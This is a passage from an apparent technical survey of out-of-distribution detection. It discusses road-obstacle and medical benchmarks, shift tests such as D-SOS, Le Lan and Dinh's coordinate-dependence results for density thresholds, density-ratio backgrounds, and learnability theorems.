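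Chan and colleagues attribute such failures to the variety of road surfaces in the obstacle images. Under a lenient overlap criterion, embedding density found 243 of the 388 obstacles and maximized entropy found 252. But embedding density also produced 10,972 false regions (about 34 per image), while maximized entropy produced 151. On the distribution view, many of those alarms may have been correct, since an unfamiliar road surface does differ from the training data, but a car that braked for each of them would be useless.

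The benchmark does not test the two definitions where they differ most. Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that also count as anomalies, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, so a detector never has to flag a familiar object lying in the road. They also excluded 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather from their experiments because the shift was so large. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) presents a later benchmark with more varied weather and driving scenes. The scores in the table are no longer the best available. The method in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) ranked first on three of the five measures in Chan and colleagues' benchmark when the paper appeared.

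### Three reasons to refuse a scan

A hospital may need to refuse a scan for several unrelated reasons, and Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) distinguish three in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*. The image may have nothing to do with the task, like a hand X-ray sent to a system for chest X-rays. Someone may have prepared it incorrectly, so it is blurred or shows the chest from the wrong side. Or it may be a good image of the right body part but show a disease absent from the training data.

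The researchers tested detectors on frontal and side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and microscope slides of lymph nodes. For the frontal X-rays, they trained a network to recognize ten of the 14 conditions in a public dataset and held back the other four (an enlarged heart, nodules, masses and collapsed lungs). They let each detector learn from a few examples of unwanted images and then tested it on different ones. For example, they might give a detector images of one of the four held-back conditions and then test whether it flagged the other three. The tests contained equal numbers of wanted and unwanted images, so guessing would be right half the time.

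Many of the methods handled unrelated and badly prepared images adequately, except on the microscope slides. But on both sets of chest X-rays, no method flagged the missing conditions significantly more accurately than guessing across all the repeated trials. A good average over the three problems would therefore give a hospital little evidence that a detector can recognize a new disease.

The three problems also call for different responses. Staff can correct a wrong upload or retake a blurred image, but a scan with an unfamiliar disease needs a doctor. The danger of missing such a disease depends on how the network is used. A network that reports ten conditions as present or absent could be right about all ten on a scan that shows a collapsed lung, which is not one of them. Missing the collapsed lung would be acceptable in a tool that only helps doctors look for those ten conditions, but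 dangerous in one that sends patients home when it finds nothing.

Which images count as badly prepared also depends on the intended use. Side views of the chest are OOD in the frontal experiment, and frontal views are OOD in the side-view experiment. Cao and colleagues also class X-rays of children as badly prepared. A child's X-ray may be technically perfect, so the only reason to exclude it can be that the system is for other patients. *DIAGNOSE* (2022), a paper on keeping unwanted images out of medical training data, makes this dependence explicit by counting scans that slice the body in two other directions as OOD when the deployed system will work on horizontal slices.

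The standard distinction between covariate and semantic shift fits these cases less well. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), another medical benchmark, describes an earlier evaluation that treated a change of scanner as a covariate shift, an unseen disease as a near semantic shift and a different organ as a far one. It also reports that Hong and colleagues, in a review of the field, think the distinction between covariate and near semantic shifts does not entirely apply to medical images.

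### Testing for harm instead of change

Organizations that monitor a system in use often compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch. A standard two-sample test checks whether the two batches come from the same distribution, and with enough data it will detect differences that nobody cares about. If 50 percent of 50,000 old pet photographs show cats and 51 percent of 50,000 new ones do, the p-value is about 0.002.

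*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) proposes D-SOS, a test with a different null hypothesis, which is that the new batch is not substantively worse than the reference batch. The user chooses a score that is higher for worse inputs. The score can measure how unusual an input is or stand in for the model's performance, for example by measuring how uncertain the model is. For any threshold t, each batch's contamination rate C(t) is the share of its inputs that score above t.

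D-SOS compares the contamination rates over all thresholds and gives more weight to high ones, where the most worrying inputs are. The result is a weighted version of the AUROC:

$$T=\int w(t)\,C_{new}(t)\,dF_{ref}(t)$$

Here F_ref is the distribution of the reference scores and w(t) is the weight at threshold t. If all the weights were 1, T would be the ordinary AUROC. Suppose 10 percent of the reference inputs score above 5 and 1 percent score above 9. If 10 percent of a new batch scores above 5 and 5 percent scores above 9, the batch has many more extreme inputs, and the weights make that difference count for more.

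To get a p-value, the test pools the scores, reassigns them at random to "reference" and "new", and calculates T again many times. The p-value is the share of these reassignments that give a T at least as large as the real one. With four reference scores and two new scores, there are 15 ways to choose which two are new. If the two new scores are the highest of the six, only one of the 15 gives a T that large, and p is 1/15, or about 0.07. If they are the lowest, p is 1 even if the new inputs are very different from the old ones, because they are not worse by the chosen score.

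The reference scores must come from data that the scoring model did not train on. R-universe's *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the manual for the D-SOS software, warns that the test is otherwise invalid, because the model has fitted its training data but not the new data.

The meaning of "worse" depends mostly on the choice of score. D-SOS is close to the distribution view if the score measures how unusual inputs are, and close to the error view if it measures how likely errors are. D-SOS also doesn't fully solve the problem of large samples. Even a very small rise in the contamination rate will be statistically significant if the batches are large enough, so the user still has to look at the size of the change.

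*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) measures harm more directly. Its test raises an alarm when a loss the user chooses, such as the error rate, rises significantly. The test needs no outlier score, but someone has to find out the correct answers to calculate an error rate. The paper also criticizes D-SOS because it is designed to be run only once. A company that ran an independent test at the 5 percent level every week for a year would have a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changed. The paper's test controls the false-alarm rate under continuous monitoring, without restricting the form of the shift.

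A model's average performance can be acceptable even if the model has become worse for a particular group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a framework for finding such uneven losses, with separate tests for changes in the inputs and in the outcomes. However, all these methods compare groups of inputs, so a hospital can use them to detect that this month's scans are causing trouble, but not to decide whether to trust an individual scan.

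### Purpose and domain in official documents

European rules and guidance use similar ideas. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be representative in view of that purpose and to reflect the setting of use as far as the purpose requires. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European aviation regulator, EASA, uses "operational design domain" to mean the operating conditions under which a learned component should work as designed.

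Under definitions like these, two identical classifiers can have different boundaries because their makers wrote different instructions. But under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must consider misuse they could reasonably foresee, such as a customer pointing the pet door's camera at the street, as well as the uses their instructions describe.

### What a written domain leaves out

Nobody can list every condition that matters. Sinha and colleagues accept that engineers generally cannot identify every aspect of a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components, and conclude that provable safety is virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions. For example, a car approved for dry motorways in daylight might come up behind a truck carrying traffic lights. The scene meets every written condition, so it is in-distribution if the conditions are read literally. A defender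 of the deployment view can reply that whoever wrote the conditions never meant to cover such a scene, but then someone has to interpret what they meant. The distribution view has an advantage here, since a model of ordinary road images might flag the scene even though nobody had thought of it.

A company can also move a written boundary without changing the system. If the maker of the pet door deletes the words "and by night" from the manual, the night cat becomes OOD. That is reasonable for deciding what the maker has promised, but it would also let a maker disown past failures by narrowing the domain. Customers also may not follow the manual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* mentions cars designed for American roads that people import into the United Kingdom.

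The night cat also illustrates the opposite problem. The pet door's domain includes night, but the classifier's training data contained no night photographs. An engineer who relied on the domain alone would accept the image with no evidence that the classifier can handle it.

The natural reply is to monitor the limits of the car's approved domain separately from the limits of its training data. A clock, a rain sensor and a satellite position can show whether the car has left its domain, while a detector on the camera images can flag scenes that the training data do not cover. The two alarms also require different responses. A car that drives into snow without approval for snow should hand over control or stop, even if its training data include many similar scenes. A rare sign inside the domain also calls for caution, but the manufacturer should then collect more data, because the car is supposed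 to handle that sign.

Two monitors still miss the inputs in the gaps that the survey labels B, which are inside both boundaries but which the model gets wrong. Those inputs are outside the model's scope, and detecting them requires an error monitor. Both boundary monitors may also miss the truck, because the weather, the road and the time of day are all as approved, and an image detector may find nothing unusual about a row of traffic lights.

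## Whether a distribution determines its own outliers

A detector can mark the limits of the training data only if the training distribution has limits. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a probability density does not determine those limits. They assume a perfect model of the distribution, so their argument does not depend on generative models estimating densities badly.

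Le Lan and Dinh begin by comparing outliers with labels. A program can store a photograph of a cat as red, green and blue values, as hue, saturation and brightness, or in encrypted form, and the correct label is still "cat". With unlimited data, a good learning method should arrive at the same labels from any of these versions, because they contain the same information. They hold that, likewise, an anomaly detector with unlimited data and model capacity should give the same result under any continuous, invertible change of representation. They accept that with limited data a good representation can help a method learn.

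### A rod measured in three ways

Suppose a workshop makes round rods of equal length with radii x between 0 and 1 centimeter, and the radii have density p(x) = 2x, so thick rods are more common than thin ones. An inspector could also record a rod's weight, which is proportional to x², or its stiffness against bending, which is proportional to x⁴. If z = f(x) is the new measurement, its density is

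$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

The density falls where f spreads the rods apart and rises where f crowds them together. In several dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which f stretches volume at a point, replaces f′. The table gives the densities of two rods, with weight and stiffness each scaled to 1 for the thickest rod.

| Measurement | Density of the thin rod (x = 0.1) | Density of the thick rod (x = 0.9) |
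|---|---|---|
| Radius, x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Weight, x² | 1 | 1 |
| Stiffness, x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

A density threshold that flags 5 percent of the rods picks those thinner than 0.224 centimeters if the inspector records radius, and those thicker than 0.975 centimeters if the inspector records stiffness. These two groups from the same set of rods have no members in common. If the inspector records weight, every rod has density 1, so any threshold flags all of them or none.

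The typicality test, which flags inputs whose log-density is far from the average, does a little better on this example. If rods are measured by radius, a rod's distance from the average log-density is |log x + ½|. If they are measured by stiffness, the distance is exactly twice that, so the test flags the same rods. But if they are measured by weight, every rod has the average log-density, so the test flags none.

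The in-distribution region is usually defined as the smallest region that holds 95 percent of the probability. Infinitely many regions hold 95 percent, so picking the smallest requires choosing how to measure size. The same choice affects the puzzle that led to typicality, which is that a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian has high density at the origin even though samples practically never reach it. If we describe each point by its distance r from the origin and 999 angles, the density gains a factor of r⁹⁹⁹. It is then zero at the origin and, in any given direction, highest at a radius of about 31.6, where the samples are. A plain density threshold in these coordinates would flag the uniformly gray image that typicality was meant to catch.

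### Any ranking from one distribution

The distribution of rods is uniform when they are measured by weight. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a map can make any distribution uniform if its density is positive throughout a convex region. The map replaces an input's first coordinate with the share of the distribution that lies below it, then the second with the share below it among inputs that have the same first coordinate, and so on through the rest. The results are uniform on a cube, where every point has density 1 and is perfectly typical. The map is invertible, so it loses no information about the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh argue that if nobody can identify the outliers in the cube, the original distribution did not determine them either.

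Their Proposition 1 goes further. Take any continuous score s that stays above some positive number. There is an invertible map after which the density at every input x equals s(x). It leaves all coordinates alone except the last, which becomes

$$z_D=\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

This stretches the last coordinate by a factor of p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. In the stiffness example, the score 1/(2x²) gives p/s = 4x³, which integrates to x⁴. In a photograph of 3,072 numbers, rescaling a single number could therefore reverse the whole ranking, though the amount of rescaling would have to depend on the other 3,071. The typicality test can be made to fail too. If s is 0.1 inside a region of ordinary inputs that holds 5 percent of the probability, and 1 outside it, with a smooth transition, both tests will flag that region.

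Fixing the distribution in advance does not prevent this. Normalizing flows and variational autoencoders learn coordinates in which the data should follow a standard Gaussian, whose density is known. But Proposition 2 shows that in two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the region, there is a continuous invertible map that exchanges their densities and leaves the distribution unchanged.

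The rods can be measured in a second way that gives the same distribution but puts individual rods in different places in it. For a rod of radius x, let y = √(1 − x²), which is the radius of a second rod made from the extra material in the thickest rod. The density of y is 2y, just as the density of x is 2x. But the rod with x = 0.1 has y ≈ 0.995, so its density is 0.2 when measured by x and 1.99 when measured by y. The reverse is true of the rod with x ≈ 0.995. Someone who knew only the distribution of a measurement could not tell whether the measurement was x or y.

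In one dimension this reversal is the only possibility, but in higher dimensions one can choose the two points freely. The proof first makes the distribution uniform. It then stretches the space so that a ball centered halfway between the two points contains both, and rotates the ball shell by shell. The shell containing the two points makes half a turn, so the points swap. Shells nearer the surface turn less, and the surface stays still. Rotation does not change volume, so the distribution remains uniform, and undoing the earlier steps restores the original distribution.

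This also applies to SITN, the detector that runs an image backward through a flow and checks whether the resulting numbers look like Gaussian noise. A perfect flow followed by a map of this kind is another perfect flow. SITN could flag different images with each flow at the same false-alarm rate, and P gives no reason to prefer either flow.

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with ordinary pixel values. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them close to black, with a few white ones and even fewer in a particular dark gray. In the space of red, green and blue values, the near-black pixels spread over a cube of volume 1,000, and the white and gray pixels each fill a cube of volume 1. Gray pixels have probability 1/10,000. The paper prints the white share of the remaining probability as 1001⁻³, but its arithmetic requires 1/1001, which gives about 16 white pixels. White and near-black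 pixels then have the same density, about 0.001, and gray pixels have a density of 0.0001. Both the density threshold and the typicality test therefore flag the gray pixels and accept the white ones, although a person looking at the image would pick out the white ones.

This example is weaker than the propositions. The gray pixels are ten times rarer than the white ones, so flagging them is defensible. The white pixels stand out to a viewer because they are far from the others in color, and density at a point does not measure that distance. The example shows that density can disagree with human judgment, but not that density is arbitrary.

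### Natural coordinates

A defender of the distribution view can fairly object that no engineer would use the maps in the propositions, which depend on P itself and which Le Lan and Dinh designed to cause the problem. On this view, the problem should disappear if people measure things in natural units.

Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) tested how changing coordinates affects outlier selection in particle physics data. Their paper, *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, points out that a linear change of units, such as grams to kilograms, never alters the ranking of points by density, because it stretches space equally everywhere. Nonlinear changes can alter it, and physicists use them routinely. Each simulated collision in their data produces two jets (sprays of particles), with masses m₁ and m₂. Because the masses cover a wide range, many analyses use their logarithms,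 which multiplies the density by m₁m₂. The researchers selected the 1 percent of ordinary collisions that looked most anomalous, first using the masses and then using the logarithms. The two selections agreed on only about 20 percent of the events. Part of the disagreement may come from errors in estimating the densities, which the researchers fitted with a normalizing flow, but mass and log mass are both natural choices.

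Images have the same problem on a larger scale. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reports that switching from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value raised the bits per dimension of 20 CIFAR-10 images by between 0.18 and 1.76. That spread of 1.58 is larger than the gap of about 1.07 that made house numbers look more normal than CIFAR-10 images. The experiment shows that a change of color model could move individual images across a threshold, but not whether it would reverse the order of the two datasets.

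The usual pixel values are not a neutral record of the scene either, because people have changed the representation for reasons unrelated to outliers. Le Lan and Dinh mention that manufacturers tuned film and sensors to perform well on the "Shirley card", a reference portrait for balancing colors, and that people who build datasets often shrink the images.

Adopting pixel values as a convention makes density thresholds well defined, and two engineers who follow the convention will flag the same inputs. But the outliers then depend on the convention as well as on P, and the convention has no particular connection to the inputs that anyone wants to catch.

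The argument does not apply to the version of the distribution view that defines OOD by origin. Whether a photograph came from P is a fact about its history, which storing it in another format does not change. A conformal p-value also keeps its false-alarm guarantee in any coordinates, but P does not supply the score that determines which inputs the test flags.

### Inputs that P can never produce

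The support of P, the region in which P can produce inputs, is the same under every choice of coordinates. An input outside it has density zero, and multiplying or dividing zero by a stretching factor still gives zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use this to argue against Le Lan and Dinh, whose propositions assume that the density is positive everywhere.

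Zhang and colleagues think CIFAR-10 and SVHN's house numbers have disjoint supports, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. They call this assumption untestable. If it holds, a perfect model would assign every house number zero density and separate the two datasets completely. The high densities that real models assign to house numbers would then be estimation errors.

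A model good enough to generate convincing images can still give higher probabilities to images from another source, because very little error is needed. Suppose P is uniform over a million images and another source is uniform over 10,000 different ones. If a model moves 1 percent of its probability to the second group, each image in that group gets a probability of 10⁻⁶, while each image from P gets only 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Yet 99 percent of the model's samples still come from P, and its average log-likelihood on images from P drops only from −13.816 to −13.826. If the second group has 100 images, moving a hundredth of a percent is enough. Images of house numbers may well be such a small group, since they are smooth and there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

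Zhang and colleagues also argue that the alternative has implausible consequences. Their Proposition 2 states that if the supports overlap, no detector can separate the two sources without error, because any verdict on an input that both sources can produce will be wrong for one of them. But the proposition gives no minimum for the error, so detection can be perfect for practical purposes even when the supports overlap. For example, two Gaussians whose means are a thousand standard deviations apart overlap everywhere, yet a threshold halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one in 10⁵⁴⁰⁰⁰ draws.

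Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to both datasets makes both supports cover the whole pixel space. Noise too faint to see would make disjoint supports overlap. Support is therefore a fragile basis for a definition, because two sources that no one could tell apart in practice can have completely different supports. The supports may still be disjoint without the noise.

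A finite sample cannot show whether an input lies outside the support or is only very rare. For example, 50,000 pet photographs without a wolf do not rule out a source that produces wolves very rarely. With that many draws, any rule that examines only the sample will almost always give the same result whether house numbers lie outside the support or turn up once in five million draws. An engineer could assume that the density never falls below some minimum inside the support, which would make a large gap in the data evidence of a boundary. But density and gap size are both defined in terms of volume, so the answer would again depend on the choice of coordinates.

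The claim about CIFAR-10 is believable because we know that people built the dataset by collecting pictures of ten kinds of thing. This is a good reason, but it comes from outside the sample.

Another objection is that stored images are not continuous. Each pixel takes one of a limited number of values, so every exact image has a probability, and renaming the images does not change it. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not apply directly here, but argue that the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possible inputs. If the workshop sorts its rods by radius into ten bins of equal width, the bin with the thinnest rods holds 1 percent of them and the bin with the thickest holds 19 percent. If it sorts them into ten equal bins by stiffness instead, the lowest bin holds about 32 percent and the highest 5 percent.

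Accepting the division does not settle which set of inputs to call normal. Zhang and colleagues consider a long sequence of independent ones and zeros in which each entry has a 75 percent chance of being a one. For a length of 100, the sequence of all ones is outside the typical set, but it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability, so small size and high probability do not single out the typical set.

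### Ratios and their backgrounds

Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in comparing P with a second distribution. A density-ratio detector flags an input when

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}<\lambda$$

where q is the density of a background distribution, a guess about where unwanted inputs come from. A change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If a second workshop makes rods with uniformly distributed radii, then q(x) = 1 and the ratio is 2x. Measured by stiffness, p becomes 1/(2x²) and q becomes 1/(4x³), and the ratio is still 2x. The detector flags thin rods in either case.

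The result does depend on the background. If the second workshop's rods are instead uniform in stiffness, q(x) is 4x³ and the ratio is 1/(2x²), so the detector flags thick rods. The two backgrounds therefore give the same two results that the density threshold gave for radius and stiffness. A density threshold is a ratio with a constant background, as Bishop had recognized. Choosing coordinates therefore amounts to choosing a background, a choice that the ratio still requires but makes explicit.

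Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, therefore regard the ratio as the principled method, not as a repair for density. If q is the true source of the unwanted inputs, a ratio test has the greatest power at any given false-alarm rate. In their example, P is a standard Gaussian and the other source is a much narrower Gaussian with the same center. Inputs from the narrow source have higher density under P on average than P's own inputs do. If the narrow source has a standard deviation of 0.1, a ratio test that flags everything within 0.216 of the center catches 97 percent of that source's inputs at a false-alarm rate of 17 percent. A density threshold would flag the tails and miss nearly all of the narrow source's inputs.

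Kasieczka and colleagues found the expected stability in practice. They estimated a ratio by training a classifier to separate ordinary events from a mixture in which 10 percent were the signal they sought. The classifier performed equally well in all the coordinates they tried, while a normalizing flow and an autoencoder did not. However, the classifier was trained on a sample that contained the anomalies.

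Engineers who lack such a sample use a stand-in. Zhang and Wischik show that many published detectors are ratios with different backgrounds, including a large collection of miscellaneous images, the training images with random changes, and a distribution derived from an image compressor, in which images that compress well are more probable. A detector that flags inputs when a classifier's output has high entropy H, meaning that the classifier is undecided, also fits the scheme. Its implied background is proportional to

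$$e^{H(x)}\,p(x)$$

which is P itself, reweighted toward images on which the classifier is undecided. The density p cancels in the ratio, so such a detector carries no information about how rare an input is.

Using a stand-in for the background distribution can also make a score depend on coordinates again. Dauncey and colleagues give the example of a background made by replacing random pixels with uniformly distributed values, since values that are uniform in one color model are not uniform in another. They propose a different score, based on how strongly an input would change a generative model's parameters if training continued on it. The stretching factor does not depend on the parameters, so it drops out of the gradient, and the score is the same in all coordinates. It beat the typicality test for most of the models and pairs of datasets they tried. However, they caution that the parameters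 often still encode assumptions about which inputs are similar. Two networks that represent P equally well can have different gradients, so the score can depend on the choice of network, much as earlier scores depended on the choice of coordinates.

A background can be chosen without choosing a task. The owner of the unlabeled pet photographs could use commonly uploaded photographs as the same background for the cat-and-dog classifier, the breed classifier and the model that estimates weight. The coordinate argument therefore defeats the claim that density under P alone identifies the outliers, but it does not show that labels or purposes are needed to identify them. Still, it is hard to choose a background well without knowing what matters. Zhang and Wischik suggest defining the meaningful features of P as those that the background lacks. By that definition, the meaningful feature of the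 pet photographs is the animal if the background is other daylight scenes, but the light if the background is the same animals at night.

### Densities of learned features

Learned features offer another way to choose coordinates. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* defends density thresholds in spaces where the OOD data are uniform, and conjectures that one can always transform the data into such a space. The map that Le Lan and Dinh use to make a distribution uniform would do this for any OOD distribution Q that meets its conditions. But building that map requires knowing Q, and the density of P in the new space is the ratio p/q.

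Without knowing Q, one can hope that a classifier's features come close to such a space. The paper tests this by fitting a diffusion model, a flexible density estimator, to the features of a ResNet-18 image classifier. The table compares its AUROC with those of a simple Gaussian fitted to the same features and the best of six established detectors. "Near" and "far" refer to how closely the OOD data resemble the training classes.

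| Training data | OOD data | Diffusion model's density | Simple Gaussian | Best of six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.939 |

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) fits a diffusion model to the features of a pretrained encoder and flags inputs with low likelihood. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the method separated house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933, avoiding the best-known failure of pixel densities. On ImageNet-200, it was close to chance for near-OOD data and did worse than a simple Gaussian. The paper suggests that the diffusion model was too small or poorly trained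 for 200 classes. That may be right, but the results do not yet show that using features solves the problem in general.

Unlike the maps in the propositions, a network usually discards information when it computes features. If two photographs have the same features, no density of those features can separate them. Le Lan and Dinh add that even if the features contained only relevant information, with one coordinate for each meaningful property, an invertible change of those coordinates could still put the inputs in any order of density.

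The ResNet-18 features also came from training on labels, so a density over those features depends on the task as well as on the images. The most reliable of the paper's own methods on ImageNet-200 used labels a second time. It took the classifier's five most probable classes for each image and compared how well the diffusion model predicted noise given each class. Its AUROC on near OOD data was 0.809, compared with 0.522 for the density alone.

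## Whether a detector can work without a stated alternative

Someone who defines OOD by origin can accept everything that Le Lan and Dinh prove. "Not drawn from P" has a definite meaning even if nobody can specify a second distribution that the input might have come from. But a detector receives only the input, and a single input may contain no evidence about its origin.

Suppose a working machine prints whole numbers from 1 to 100 with equal probability, so P is uniform. If the machine jams and prints only 7s, its next 7 is OOD because it did not come from a working machine. However, every number has the same log-probability under P, −log 100, so a threshold on log p flags either all hundred numbers or none. The typicality test flags none, because each number's log-probability equals the average under P.

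A technician who suspected a jam at 7 could flag every 7, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a power of 100 percent. But if the technician knows only that machines sometimes jam, and considers a jam at any number equally likely, a jammed machine has the same 1 percent chance of printing 7 as a working one. The printed number is then no evidence of whether the machine is jammed.

Any fixed detector for this machine amounts to a list of numbers to flag. A list of five numbers has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It catches every jam at those five numbers and none at the other 95, so its average power over the hundred possible jams is also 5 percent. Choosing a different five numbers changes which jams the technician catches, but not the average.

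### Alternatives with the same scores as P

Zhang and colleagues, who blame the house-number failure on errors in density models, prove a general result of this kind. Their Proposition 1 covers any detector that calculates a score φ(x) from a single input, even one that knows P perfectly, as long as different inputs share a score with some probability. For any such detector, there is a distribution Q, different from P, for which the detector's power equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold.

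The proof constructs Q by grouping inputs that have the same score. Within some of the groups, it moves probability from one part of the group to another and leaves the group's total unchanged. Q now differs from P, but for every set A of scores

$$Q(\phi(X)\in A)=P(\phi(X)\in A)$$

Whichever scores the detector flags, it flags the same share of inputs from both distributions, so its AUROC is 0.5. In the printing machine example, log p gives all hundred numbers the same score, so the scores stay the same when the jam makes the machine print only 7.

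Zhang and colleagues give an example in which P is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, whose density depends only on distance from the origin. To sample from their Q, draw a point from P and, if its two coordinates have different signs, flip the sign of the second. The coordinates are independent under P but have a correlation of about 0.64 under Q. To sample from a third distribution, R, draw a point from P and move it to the line where the coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. No test based on p(x) alone, including a log-density threshold and the typicality test, has any power against Q or R.

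But P has zero probability of producing a point exactly on the diagonal, so a detector that checks whether the coordinates are equal would catch every point from R with no false alarms. The proposition shows that each score fails on at least one alternative, which can differ between scores, without establishing one alternative on which every score fails.

Using several scores helps to a limited extent. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the proposition to show that two different alternatives can both have the same scores as P, so the score can't separate them from each other either. In their experiments with CIFAR-10, detectors had high AUROCs against many kinds of OOD image, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily, and a classifier given only the scores was much worse at identifying the kind. Their method therefore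 collects several statistics at successive stages of a diffusion model.

With more statistics, fewer inputs share all the same values, so Q can differ from P in fewer ways without being detected. But the detector must still either flag or accept each input. If it flags a region that holds 5 percent of P's probability, its power is 5 percent against any Q that also puts 5 percent there, however many statistics define the region.

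Some of these failures are harmless. For example, reversing the sign of all 3,072 numbers that SITN tests changes neither of its two statistics. Suppose a source takes images from P and reverses all the signs whenever the first number is negative. With a perfect flow, this source never produces half of the images that P can produce, and it produces the rest twice as often. SITN flags this source's images no more often than it flags images from P, but P could have produced every one of them, so few users would want an alarm. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that no single test can detect every form of dependence among the numbers.

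### Dividing up the false alarms

In practice, an engineer can tolerate only a limited rate of false alarms and must decide which inputs to flag within that limit. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution and the engineer accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The table gives the power of four rules against three other normal distributions.

| Numbers flagged | Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | Mean −3, standard deviation 1 | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 |
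|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.645 | 0.91 | 0.000002 | About 0 |
| More than 1.96 from 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | About 0 |
| Less than 0.063 from 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.47 |
| More than 2.24 or less than 0.031 from 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The rule in the second row is the usual test for an extreme value. It catches most numbers from the distributions centered at 3 and −3, but practically none from the narrow one, whose numbers all lie near 0. The rule in the third row does the opposite. The rule in the last row splits the allowance equally between the tails and the center. It catches some numbers from all three distributions, but fewer from each than a rule that uses the whole allowance where that distribution's numbers mostly lie.

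The first rule has the greatest possible power against the distribution centered at 3, because it amounts to a density-ratio test for that pair. *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics* (2025) uses the ratio test as a benchmark in its simulations, but notes that it can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true distribution. The paper's test, PITOS, did well on distributions that common tests often miss. On a distribution moderately close to P, it had the lowest power of the tests compared, though the differences were small.

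A conformal p-value could keep the false-alarm rate of any of these rules at 5 percent, but it gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. The same trade-off appeared with images. Li and colleagues found that the feature directions that worked best for one OOD dataset worked worse on others.

Detection can become easy once someone names the alternative. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++, a generative model, on pictures of clothing and used its likelihood to detect handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.097, much worse than chance. They then trained it to give clothing high likelihoods and digits low ones, and the AUROC rose to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Because this training used digits, the result does not show that the model would detect a third kind of image.

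### Learning from examples of P alone

Proposition 1 assumes that the detector knows P, but engineers have only examples from P. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study what an algorithm can learn from these examples. They consider a collection of possible pairs of P and Q, and a family of rules from which the algorithm chooses. OOD detection is learnable if, given enough examples, a single algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best rule in the family for every pair in the collection. Test inputs are drawn from a mixture of P and Q in proportions the algorithm does not know.

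If the collection contains every possible pair of distributions, detection is not learnable for any family with at least two rules for what to flag, because P and Q can overlap. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 2, and Q is uniform between 1 and 3. Numbers below 1 must come from P and numbers above 2 must come from Q, but a number between 1 and 2 could come from either. If 10 percent of the inputs come from Q, accepting the numbers in the overlap gives an error rate of 5 percent. If 90 percent come from Q, accepting them gives an error rate of 45 percent, while flagging them gives 5 percent. The training examples all come from P in both cases, so the algorithm can't use them to determine which rule is better.

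Suppose that Q never produces anything P can produce. Knowing P exactly would then be enough for detection, but having only examples from P often isn't. Fang and colleagues show that detection is still not learnable for many families of rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. For fully connected neural networks, they show that some network size makes detection learnable in this setting if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each allow about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images, so meeting it gives an engineer little practical assurance.

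Detection can be learnable under other restrictions. If there are finitely many candidates for P and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. This condition requires that, for each P, a single rule be almost the best available both on P's inputs and on the inputs of every Q paired with P. With a suitable family of rules, detection is also learnable if the space of inputs is bounded and closed and a minimum distance separates P's inputs from Q's. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work universally, and that different situations need different algorithms.

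Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability and show that some of what these theorems rule out is then possible. "Uniform" learnability requires one number of examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every pair in the collection. "Non-uniform" learnability lets the algorithm keep drawing examples until it meets a stopping rule, so the number can depend on P. The table gives their main results.

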